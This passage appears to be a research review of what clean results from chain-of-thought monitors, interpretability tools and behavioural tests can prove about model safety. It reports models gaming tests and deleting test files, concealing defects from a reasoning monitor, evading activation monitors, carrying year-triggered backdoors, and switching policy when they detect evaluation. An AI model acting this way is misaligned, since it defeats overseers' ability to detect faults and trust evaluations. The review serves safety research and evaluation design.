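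Safety rules can also introduce selection. The September guidelines, as The Indian Express describes them, recommend that developers track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block a run. A threshold is useful because it forces somebody to act on a bad reading. But if a team can adjust a blocked run until the measure drops below the threshold, the arithmetic in the table applies to that measure too.

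### When the model knows about the monitor

A model that can tell when it is being observed can change its readings even without any training on the monitor's verdicts. It might behave better during the test, so a clean reading would be correct about the test but might not apply elsewhere. It might also behave just as badly but write less about it, which would make a clean reading wrong even about the test. OpenAI says that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests.

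In the illustration, suppose a flawed model recognises half of all checks and always passes those, but passes only 10% of the rest. It then passes 55% of the time, so a single pass favours soundness by only 1.7 to 1. If it recognises every check of a certain kind, repeating that kind of check adds no evidence, however carefully the developer records the attempts.

If a model knows about a monitor and deliberately reshapes its chain of thought, evaluations could overestimate its safety. OpenAI tested whether models can reshape their reasoning in this way. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes the test, which has over 14,000 tasks with instructions about the reasoning itself. For example, a model might have to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. Across more than 13 models, success rates ranged from 0.1% for DeepSeek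 R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and most were below 10%. The same models followed such instructions in their final answers between 38% and 69% of the time. Telling models they were being monitored raised their control over the reasoning by at most four percentage points.

Low control makes deliberate concealment less likely, but it doesn't show that the reasoning is complete. A model may leave out an influence without trying to, as the airline experiments showed. Avoiding a word is a different skill from leaving out a motive, so a model might be better at one than the other. The result is also specific to the models tested. GPT-5.4 Thinking controlled only 0.3% of its longer chains of thought, while OpenAI later reported more control in GPT-6 Astra.

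A model can also learn from training documents that it is monitored. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) reproduced an experiment by Haskins and colleagues on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. They trained the model on synthetic documents that first taught it to conceal product defects from customers, then described a monitor that reads its reasoning and a threat to shut it down if the monitor found signs of concealment. The documents contained no examples of obscured reasoning, and no reward depended on the reasoning. Even so, the model kept denying defects and its reasoning became harder to monitor. The final model denied a defect in 56% of the conversations where the product had one, and the monitor caught only 40% of those denials.

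This experiment shows that keeping graders away from the reasoning isn't enough if the model learns from the training text what a monitor is looking for. Because the experiment planted both the motive and the knowledge, it doesn't show how often the two arise together in ordinary training.

A model's knowledge that it is being monitored matters less when developers monitor it everywhere. If a model behaves well because it expects to be checked, and it always is, its behaviour in tests may be a good guide to its behaviour in use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings, including all internal uses with tools. But clean readings would then be evidence of how the model behaves when monitored, and only weak evidence of how a copy would behave if someone ran it without a monitor.

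### Training models to be easier to monitor

Two papers from October 2026 try to use training in the opposite direction, to make a model's reasoning more informative. Anwar and colleagues avoid using any monitor. They reward reasoning that helps to predict the output that followed it. For each prompt x, the model writes several chains of thought z with outputs o, and the reward for pair i is

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × [log P(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log(average over k of P(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

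Here |oᵢ| is the length of the output. Suppose a one-word output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of three other chains of thought for the same prompt. The average is 0.275, so the reward is log(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07. If the output were equally likely after all four, the reward would be zero, because reading the reasoning would not help predict the output.

A model could earn this reward by developing a private code between its reasoning and its output. To discourage that, the full method penalises the model for changing which outputs follow from a given chain of thought. It also focuses on the least informative reasoning, so that a model can't raise its average just by improving transcripts that were already clear.

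The researchers tested this on models whose reasoning they had first made less informative. One was Qwen2.5-7B, which they had trained to cheat on programming tests while evading a monitor that read its reasoning. They used hidden tests to identify the cheating.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Answers that cheated | Correct answers | Cheating that the monitor flagged | Other answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
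| Before the new training | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| After the full method | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| After the reward without the penalty | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |

Before the training, the monitor flagged answers that didn't cheat more often than answers that did. Afterwards, a flag had a likelihood ratio for cheating of nearly 10 with the full method and about 2.7 without the penalty. Clean readings improved much less as evidence. With the full method, the monitor still missed 63% of the cheating, so a clean reading had a likelihood ratio of about 0.65. An unflagged answer was far more likely to be honest than before, but mostly because the model cheated less.

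Anwar and colleagues distinguish "revelation", in which the model behaves as before but its reasoning exposes more, from "replacement", in which it reasons and behaves differently. Their tests suggest that replacement explains most of the rise in correct answers. In the customer-support model, denials fell from 56% to 25%, while the share of denials that the monitor caught rose from 40% to 93%, so both effects may have contributed.

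They also tried the method on a model whose reasoning they had not damaged first, and measured how well two monitors and a probe predicted whether its replies would be safe. Predictions improved on all three benchmarks. The result for SORRY-Bench, a test of responses to unsafe requests, is the most useful because the model's rate of unsafe behaviour barely changed (21.9% before and 22.8% after), so better behaviour can't explain the improvement. The accuracy of the two monitors, averaged over safe and unsafe replies, rose modestly, from 61% to 66% and from 65% to 70%.

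Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, trained models more directly to disclose what influenced them. They built pairs of prompts that differ only in an added cue, such as a suggested answer, a relevant medical finding or an incentive to deceive. Then they compared three methods:

- Fine-tuning on examples from a copy of the model that had extra guidance to explain the cue's role.
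- Reinforcement learning, with a reward of +4 when the model gave the answer that the cue favoured and a monitor found that the reasoning credited the cue, −2 when only one of these happened, and 0 when neither did.
- Training on the model's own transcripts, with a guided copy of the model scoring each token of the reasoning.

They applied each method to three models and evaluated the results with three monitors, giving 27 combinations. The usual monitorability score assumes that as many of the monitor's correct reports as possible concern answers the cue caused. Fu and colleagues add a lower bound that assumes as few as possible do. In the earlier example of 80 hinted answers, all 20 of the monitor's reports could concern the 30 answers that the hint may not have caused, so the lower bound is zero, compared with 0.4 on the usual score.

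The usual score rose in all 27 combinations and the lower bound rose in 26, with both measures multiplied by the share of other answers that the monitor correctly left unflagged. The largest gain was for Mistral Small 3.2 after reinforcement learning, from 46 to 76 on the usual score and from 37 to 62 on the lower bound. Some gains for Qwen3.5-9B were close to zero. On one task, the usual score rose by 12 points while the lower bound fell by 6.

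A model can score higher without reporting its influences accurately. If it learned to credit the hint whenever its answer matched the hint, it would get a perfect score on both measures, even though in up to 30 of the 80 cases it would have given the same answer without the hint. The reinforcement-learning reward encourages this habit because it gives +4 for crediting the cue whether or not the cue made a difference. Fu and colleagues accept that their results don't establish better detection of answers caused by a cue or more faithful reasoning, and they did not test models instructed to conceal anything.

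A reading can keep or even gain evidential value after training, but researchers can't assume that the earlier error rates still hold. They have to measure again how often the reading appears with and without the behaviour, using outcomes that played no part in the training. Anwar and colleagues did this with hidden programming tests. Fu and colleagues used different monitors for training and evaluation, which makes it less likely that the models merely learned to satisfy one monitor. However, their measures can't separate honest disclosure from a habit of crediting cues. It is unknown whether the effects of either kind of training would survive later pressure to evade a monitor.

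### Which tools to keep out of training

The same uncertainty underlies a dispute about training against interpretability tools. If a probe or an NLA finds a flaw, developers could train the model until the tool no longer finds it. The objection is that the flaw may remain after the tool stops detecting it. Reading activations instead of text doesn't remove this problem. Zhou and Tao cite experiments in which models learned to evade activation monitors without changing their behaviour, and the evasion carried over to probes that weren't used in training.

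People who want to use the tools to correct models can reply that finding a flaw has little value if nobody is allowed to act on it. A flaw that developers leave in place will do harm in use, while any loss of evidence is uncertain and other tools may make up for it. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI turned the observed failures into tests and found that improving the model's performance on them also led to safer behaviour in deployment. This gives some support for acting on known failures, but the tests measured behaviour, so the result doesn't show that training on an interpretability readout would work as well.

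Part of the disagreement is about how much worse a hidden flaw is than a visible one. Suppose a tool has found the same flaw in 100 models, and training against the tool would remove it from 80 of them and hide it in the other 20. If developers would otherwise have released all 100, the training reduces total harm unless a hidden flaw does at least five times as much harm as a known one that people can guard against. If developers would have withheld the flawed models, the training puts 20 models with hidden flaws into use where there would have been none. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers for a frontier model.

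Developers can also use a tool without training on its score by tracing its readings back to faulty training examples, as researchers did with an NLA and Opus 4.6's answers in Russian. Removing those examples doesn't reward the model for the NLA's text, so training doesn't directly push the model to change what the NLA detects. But if the developer keeps making changes until the NLA's descriptions look right, the selection problem applies again.

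A held-out tool is one whose readings developers don't use to train the model or choose between versions. In the illustration, a model that passed within ten attempts had a ratio of only 1.5 in its favour. If it then passes one new held-out check with the same error rates, and the two checks' mistakes are independent, the ratio rises to about 15. The gain is smaller if both tools tend to miss the same flaws, or if developers respond to a failure by altering the model and rerunning the check, which is then no longer held out.

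Keeping every tool out of training would be too cautious, because some problems are easy to confirm by other means. If developers use a tool to train away a tendency to delete failing tests, they can check whether the model still deletes them, so they would notice if the training had only changed the tool's readings. They may have no such check for a flaw such as an intention to deceive, so the case for keeping at least one good tool out of training is much stronger there.

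Outsiders can judge how far a reading has influenced a model only if they know how developers used it. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will have access to records of interventions during training, and will examine whether training gave models an incentive for subversion and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Another, Goodfire, will use interpretability tools to monitor and debug training runs. If developers change a model because of what Goodfire finds, a later reading that shows no problem will be weaker evidence than a first one that shows none, and outsiders will need the intervention records to work out how much weaker.

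## What a clean reading can establish

An investigator can show that a model has a fault by finding it once, but showing that the fault is absent requires looking everywhere it could be, with a tool that would have responded to it. Coverage and detection limit describe how well a search does this. Coverage is the share of the possible places that the tool examined. The detection limit is the weakest or rarest fault that the tool would catch reliably, for instance 95% of the time.

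Low coverage limits what even a perfect tool can show. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that finds no deception circuit after examining 30% of a model's computations. Suppose the tool makes no mistakes within that 30%, and that a fault is equally likely to be anywhere in the model. A faulty model would still get a clean reading 70% of the time, a likelihood ratio of 0.7. If 5% of models have the fault, a clean reading lowers the probability that this model has it only to about 3.6%. With 95% coverage, the probability would fall to about 0.3%.

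The 30% is hypothetical, and real coverage is hard to express as a number. Researchers usually examine the most suspicious parts first, so examining 30% of the computations might cover well over 30% of the likely faults. But if training has taught a model to evade the tools, its faults are more likely to be in the parts that nobody examined.

### Layers, tokens and unexplained variance

According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's methods for Claude Mythos Preview, the company trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Each layer passes much of its information on to the next, so the autoencoder may still capture some of what is in the other layers. But some content is easier to read at one depth than at another. For example, NLAs at two-thirds depth failed to describe the scoring errors. Anthropic also trained the autoencoder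 on a snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so its features may fit other versions of the model less well.

When a tool reads only a sample of tokens, the sample size sets its detection limit. If a share f of a response's tokens would reveal the fault, a random sample of 50 misses all of them with probability (1 − f)⁵⁰. This probability falls below 5% only when f is at least about 6%, or roughly 175 tokens in a response of 3,000. Anthropic's measure of evaluation awareness used 50-token samples. Reading 500 tokens would lower the limit to about 0.6% but also produce more false alarms.

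An NLA with an FVE of 0.75 fails to reproduce a quarter of the variance in the activations, which is not necessarily a quarter of what the model represents. Suppose a feature appears at one token in a thousand and, when it does, moves the activation by as much as activations typically differ from their average. That feature accounts for about 0.1% of the total variance. An NLA that never mentioned it could still score 0.749 instead of 0.75, so a good score does not rule out that the NLA has missed a rare feature, even one that has a large effect when it appears.

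A sparse autoencoder adds another difficulty because it is a simplified stand-in for the model. Barez and colleagues point out that a mechanism missing from the stand-in may still exist in the model. They recommend that researchers state how much they examined and limit their conclusions to that. For example, a team could report that it found no deception circuit among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores, rather than claim that no such circuit exists.

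### How rare a fault a test can rule out

For behavioural tests, researchers can calculate a detection limit before they run anything. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two hypotheses about a model. Under one, it gives harmful answers at a rate p that developers consider too high. Under the other, the rate is half that. If n independent prompts produce no harmful answer, the result favours the lower rate by a factor of

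[(1 − p/2) / (1 − p)]ⁿ

The table applies this to a test of 520 prompts, the size of a public benchmark called AdvBench.

| Harm rate that would be too high | Factor in favour of half that rate after 520 clean answers | Clean answers needed for a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 1.3 | About 4,600 |
| 0.01% | 1.03 | About 46,000 |
| 0.001% | 1.003 | About 460,000 |

A test of ordinary size can therefore give good evidence about common harms, but almost none about harms that occur once in 100,000 answers. Kaur uses this to defend benchmarks against critics who call them nearly worthless. When testing whether harmful answers occur at a rate of 1% or a lower rate, a completely clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer among the 520. The single failure would favour the lower rate, because a 1% rate would produce about five failures on average. But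 one failure that others can reproduce shows that the model can give the harmful answer, while a clean result is very weak evidence that it can't.

The calculation also applies to procedures other than fixed lists of prompts. Let q₁ be the chance that a procedure finds harm in an unsafe model and q₀ the chance that it finds harm in an acceptable one. A clean result favours the acceptable model by a factor of (1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁). In Kaur's invented example, a skilled attack that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones gives a factor of 9 when it fails. An attack that succeeds against 90% of both gives no evidence either way when it fails.

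We need the same two rates for an internal tool, and q₁ is hard to measure without deliberately introducing the fault. Like Reblitz-Richardson's list of measurement errors, a developer's list of the problems its interpretability tools found can't show how many the tools missed.

All these calculations assume independent trials. If a model detects that it is being tested and follows a single policy throughout, hundreds of clean answers may reveal little more than that policy.

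### Models that behavioural tests cannot tell apart

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, examines what happens when a model can adapt to being tested. Here an aligned model is one that follows the intended rules everywhere, including where nobody tests it. The main theorem makes three assumptions:

- Evaluators observe only the model's behaviour, and only in a finite set of interactions.
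- The model can act on signals that differ between tests and real use, such as the wording of a system prompt.
- An aligned model and a misaligned one could behave identically in every tested interaction and differently elsewhere.

The theorem states that no test of this kind can then distinguish the two models. Every possible set of results is equally probable for both, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and running more tests of the same kind doesn't help.

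The proof is short because the third assumption contains most of the conclusion. The practical question is whether such pairs of models exist. Santos-Grueiro first illustrates such a pair with two simulated agents that have to cross a grid containing lava. In tests, blue guardrails always line the safe route, but in real use they appear only half the time. One agent always avoids the lava, and the other takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Across 100,000 runs in each setting, each agent failed in about 0.01% of tests. In real use, the careful agent failed 0.02% of the time and the other 48%.

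Santos-Grueiro then built a language model with this property by training Llama-3.2-3B on about 1,500 examples. The model had to output the label "REFUSE" when the system prompt said it was being evaluated and "COMPLY" when the prompt indicated deployment. On new requests with the original system prompts, it chose the right label every time. So ordinary training can produce a model that switches policy in response to a sign of testing, though Santos-Grueiro trained this model specifically to do so and the sign was explicit.

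The switch was also fragile. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the system prompts, the model gave the right label in only 459 of 2,880 cases, and two-thirds of its answers contained no valid label. This makes the model a poor example of one that infers when it is being watched. But testers who tried different wordings might have missed the hidden policy, because the model answered "COMPLY" only once in 1,440 reworded deployment prompts.

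The theorem is easy to overstate, as is the general sceptical argument about clean readings. A clean result still counts against every hypothesis on which the model would have misbehaved in the test. Santos-Grueiro says that behavioural testing remains indispensable and that compliance doesn't imply deception.

More realistic tests can also reduce the problem. A second result in the paper shows that the less a model's context reveals about whether it is being tested, the less its behaviour can differ between tests and use. If the context allows a correct guess only 55% of the time, where 50% is chance, the probability of any given action can differ by at most 10 percentage points between tests and use. That rules out the behaviour of the agent on the grid, but a fault could still appear in 5% of real conversations and never in tests.

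### Whether internal evidence restores the distinction

Santos-Grueiro argues that evaluators can avoid the theorem's conclusion by observing a model's internal states as well as its actions, which relaxes the assumption that they see only behaviour. Two models that give the same answers by different computations may have different activations. However, evaluators still see only a finite set of interactions.

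The formal condition is that the two models have different distributions of internal states in at least some tested interactions. This is too easy to satisfy to be useful by itself, because two equally honest models trained from different random starting points would also differ internally. An investigator has to know which differences indicate the fault. Recognising a test does not by itself indicate the fault, since a sound model may recognise one too. The investigator needs to know whether recognising the test changes what the model does, and current activation-reading tools did not help to predict causal effects of this kind in CHIVE.

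The faulty computation may also never run during the test. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which a model learned to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues later found that linear probes could predict whether the trigger had activated the behaviour, with an AUROC above 0.99.

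This is strong evidence that internal readings can reveal a planted fault when it becomes active, and such a probe could be very useful as a monitor after release. It is less useful to a tester who doesn't know the trigger. If every test prompt says 2023, the probe may correctly show that the fault is inactive, and the model may still insert flaws when a prompt says 2024.

In principle, researchers could answer the question from the weights without a trigger, because the weights determine the probabilities of a model's outputs for every input. But nobody can yet read a frontier model's future behaviour from its weights. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that current interpretability tools provide robust guarantees. The paper's experiments include no measurements of model internals, so they support the need for evidence beyond behaviour, but they don't show that existing tools can supply it.

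### How an audit can stay flat while a model gets worse

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) distinguishes three quantities that people often treat as one. Observed alignment is what the developer's usual evaluation measures. Audited alignment also accounts for failures found by an additional audit. True alignment accounts for every failure, including those nobody has found.

In Canale's model, C is the number of failures that the developer has found and corrected, U is the number still hidden, and p is the chance that an audit finds any one of the hidden failures. Then:

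- Observed alignment is 100%, because the developer has corrected every failure it knows about.
- Audited alignment is C / (C + pU), on average.
- True alignment is C / (C + U).

The next table uses invented numbers for three successive models. The developer has corrected 90 failures in each, but the number of hidden failures grows and the audit becomes worse at finding them.

| Model | Hidden failures | Share the audit finds | Observed alignment | Audited alignment | True alignment |
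|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 80% | 100% | 92% | 90% |
| Second | 40 | 20% | 100% | 92% | 69% |
| Third | 160 | 5% | 100% | 92% | 36% |

The audit finds eight failures each time. If the developer knew the audit's true-positive rate for each model, it could divide eight by that rate to get the number of hidden failures. If it instead used the 80% rate measured on the first model for every model, it would estimate ten hidden failures each time and conclude that alignment had stayed at 90%.

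Canale proves that an audit of this kind can't underestimate true alignment if it raises no false alarms. The audit's result is therefore an upper bound, though it may be far too high. Canale recommends planting known failures to remeasure the true-positive rate for every model size.

The model is a toy, and Canale doesn't claim that frontier models behave this way. Its hidden failures multiply fastest because Canale set them to, and the gap would close if auditing tools improved quickly enough. Canale also ran a small experiment with a planted backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only after a trigger, in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Training that targeted the known trigger removed the backdoor with 128 to 256 examples. General safety training without the trigger left it in place at four of the five sizes. The experiment shows that a developer can finish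 safety training with a fault of this kind intact, though it doesn't show that hidden failures grow with scale.

### The dispute over interpretability as assurance

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes that interpretability can become a dependable test of models. The best argument for this is that behavioural tests may not be able to separate an honest model from a capable deceiver, which can say whatever its testers want to hear. A deceptive model probably has much less control over its activations than over its words, so its internals are the obvious place to look for other evidence. Researchers have already used interpretability tools to find secret words and a hidden objective that models were trained not to reveal. Amodei's hope is about what research can achieve, so the failures of today's tools don't refute it.

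A dependable test needs a known detection limit, which better tools don't automatically provide. A developer would have to show that the test catches faults unlike any the developer has planted.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, once shared the view that interpretability could realistically lead to highly reliable safeguards. In 2025 he argued that its supporters were holding behavioural methods to a stricter standard than interpretability. Language models store many features in overlapping directions (superposition), and even the best tools make errors when reconstructing activations, so researchers can't easily tell whether they have missed the part of a model that matters. Nanda doubts that any current approach can offer something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe caused by a system far more intelligent than people. He is less sure what large numbers of automated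 researchers might achieve.

He still wants interpretability used alongside other imperfect safeguards, because it can add a lot if its errors differ from theirs. Interpretability can also improve behavioural tests. For example, researchers can suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested and then check whether it still behaves well.

Other researchers would rely mainly on behavioural evidence. Models cause harm through their actions, and a harmful action is easier to confirm than a harmful intention. Developers can use Kaur's formula to calculate a detection limit for behavioural tests. In CHIVE, a reader with only the transcript did as well as one who could also use activation-reading tools. Barez and colleagues, who mostly favour studying models' internals, ask whether developers would still need mechanistic understanding if they could guarantee safety in another way. They also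 warn that heavy investment in interpretability could delay behavioural safeguards that would reduce risk sooner.

The argument for relying on behaviour is convincing for faults that are fairly common and appear whether or not the model recognises a test. It is weak for rare catastrophic actions, which would take an impractical number of prompts to detect, and for models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Amodei's hope matters most in those cases, but no tool yet has a measured true-positive rate for natural faults of this kind. Nanda's position fits this evidence best because it supports using the tools now without treating a clean reading as a guarantee.

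### Internal readouts in developers' safety reports

Developers have begun to include internal readouts in their safety reports. Anthropic used activation oracles, attribution graphs and SAE features in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and its system card for Claude Mythos Preview included NLA descriptions. The table lists four claims from Anthropic's investigations of these two models, with the main alternative explanation for each readout and the evidence that could check it.

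| Claim | Readout | Alternative explanation | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 answered in Russian because of faulty training examples | NLA text that mentioned Russian early in the prompt | The NLA was responding to something else in the prompt | Researchers found matching examples in the training data |
| Opus 4.6 reported 491 because it had already worked out the answer | NLA text and an attribution graph | Both tools use the same activations, and the NLA suggested what to look for in the graph | Partial: the graph uses a different method |
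| Mythos Preview wrote a false flag to avoid detection | NLA text about a trick | The NLA supplied a plausible motive for a habit learned from code | The script confirms that the flag is false, but nobody tested the motive |
| Mythos Preview was thinking about a grader when it deleted a test file | NLA text about grading | The NLA was describing an ordinary task that involved tests | None: an SAE showed no such feature, and nobody established which tool was right |

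The claim about Russian is the best supported. The claims about motive and about awareness of a grader are the least supported, although they matter more for judging whether a model is deceptive.

Anthropic also suppressed Claude Opus 4.7's internal representation of being tested, and deceptive behaviour in tests rose more sharply than it had in earlier models. This change in behaviour is easier to verify than a description of what a model believes. The model may have behaved better partly because it recognised the test, or the intervention may have disrupted it in some unrelated way. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by applying random interventions of equal strength. If deception rises only when they suppress awareness of testing, the earlier clean results are weaker evidence about behaviour in real use.

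*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, praises the card for being open about its limits but argues that some of its conclusions are too confident. It objects that chain-of-thought monitoring misses reasoning that never appears in the text, that the card underestimates evaluation awareness, and that most of the evaluators come from the same model family. It adds that these objections don't show that the model is unsafe.

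Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, bases its summary partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, an earlier model that Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk. It reports that Opus 5 shows "no new concerning alignment properties". The comparison is useful if the same tests would have detected a new problem, but if both models have a fault that the tests miss, Opus 5 will look no worse than Fable 5. The claim would be easier to assess if the card listed the faults Anthropic looked for and how often the same tests had caught a planted example of each in a comparable model.
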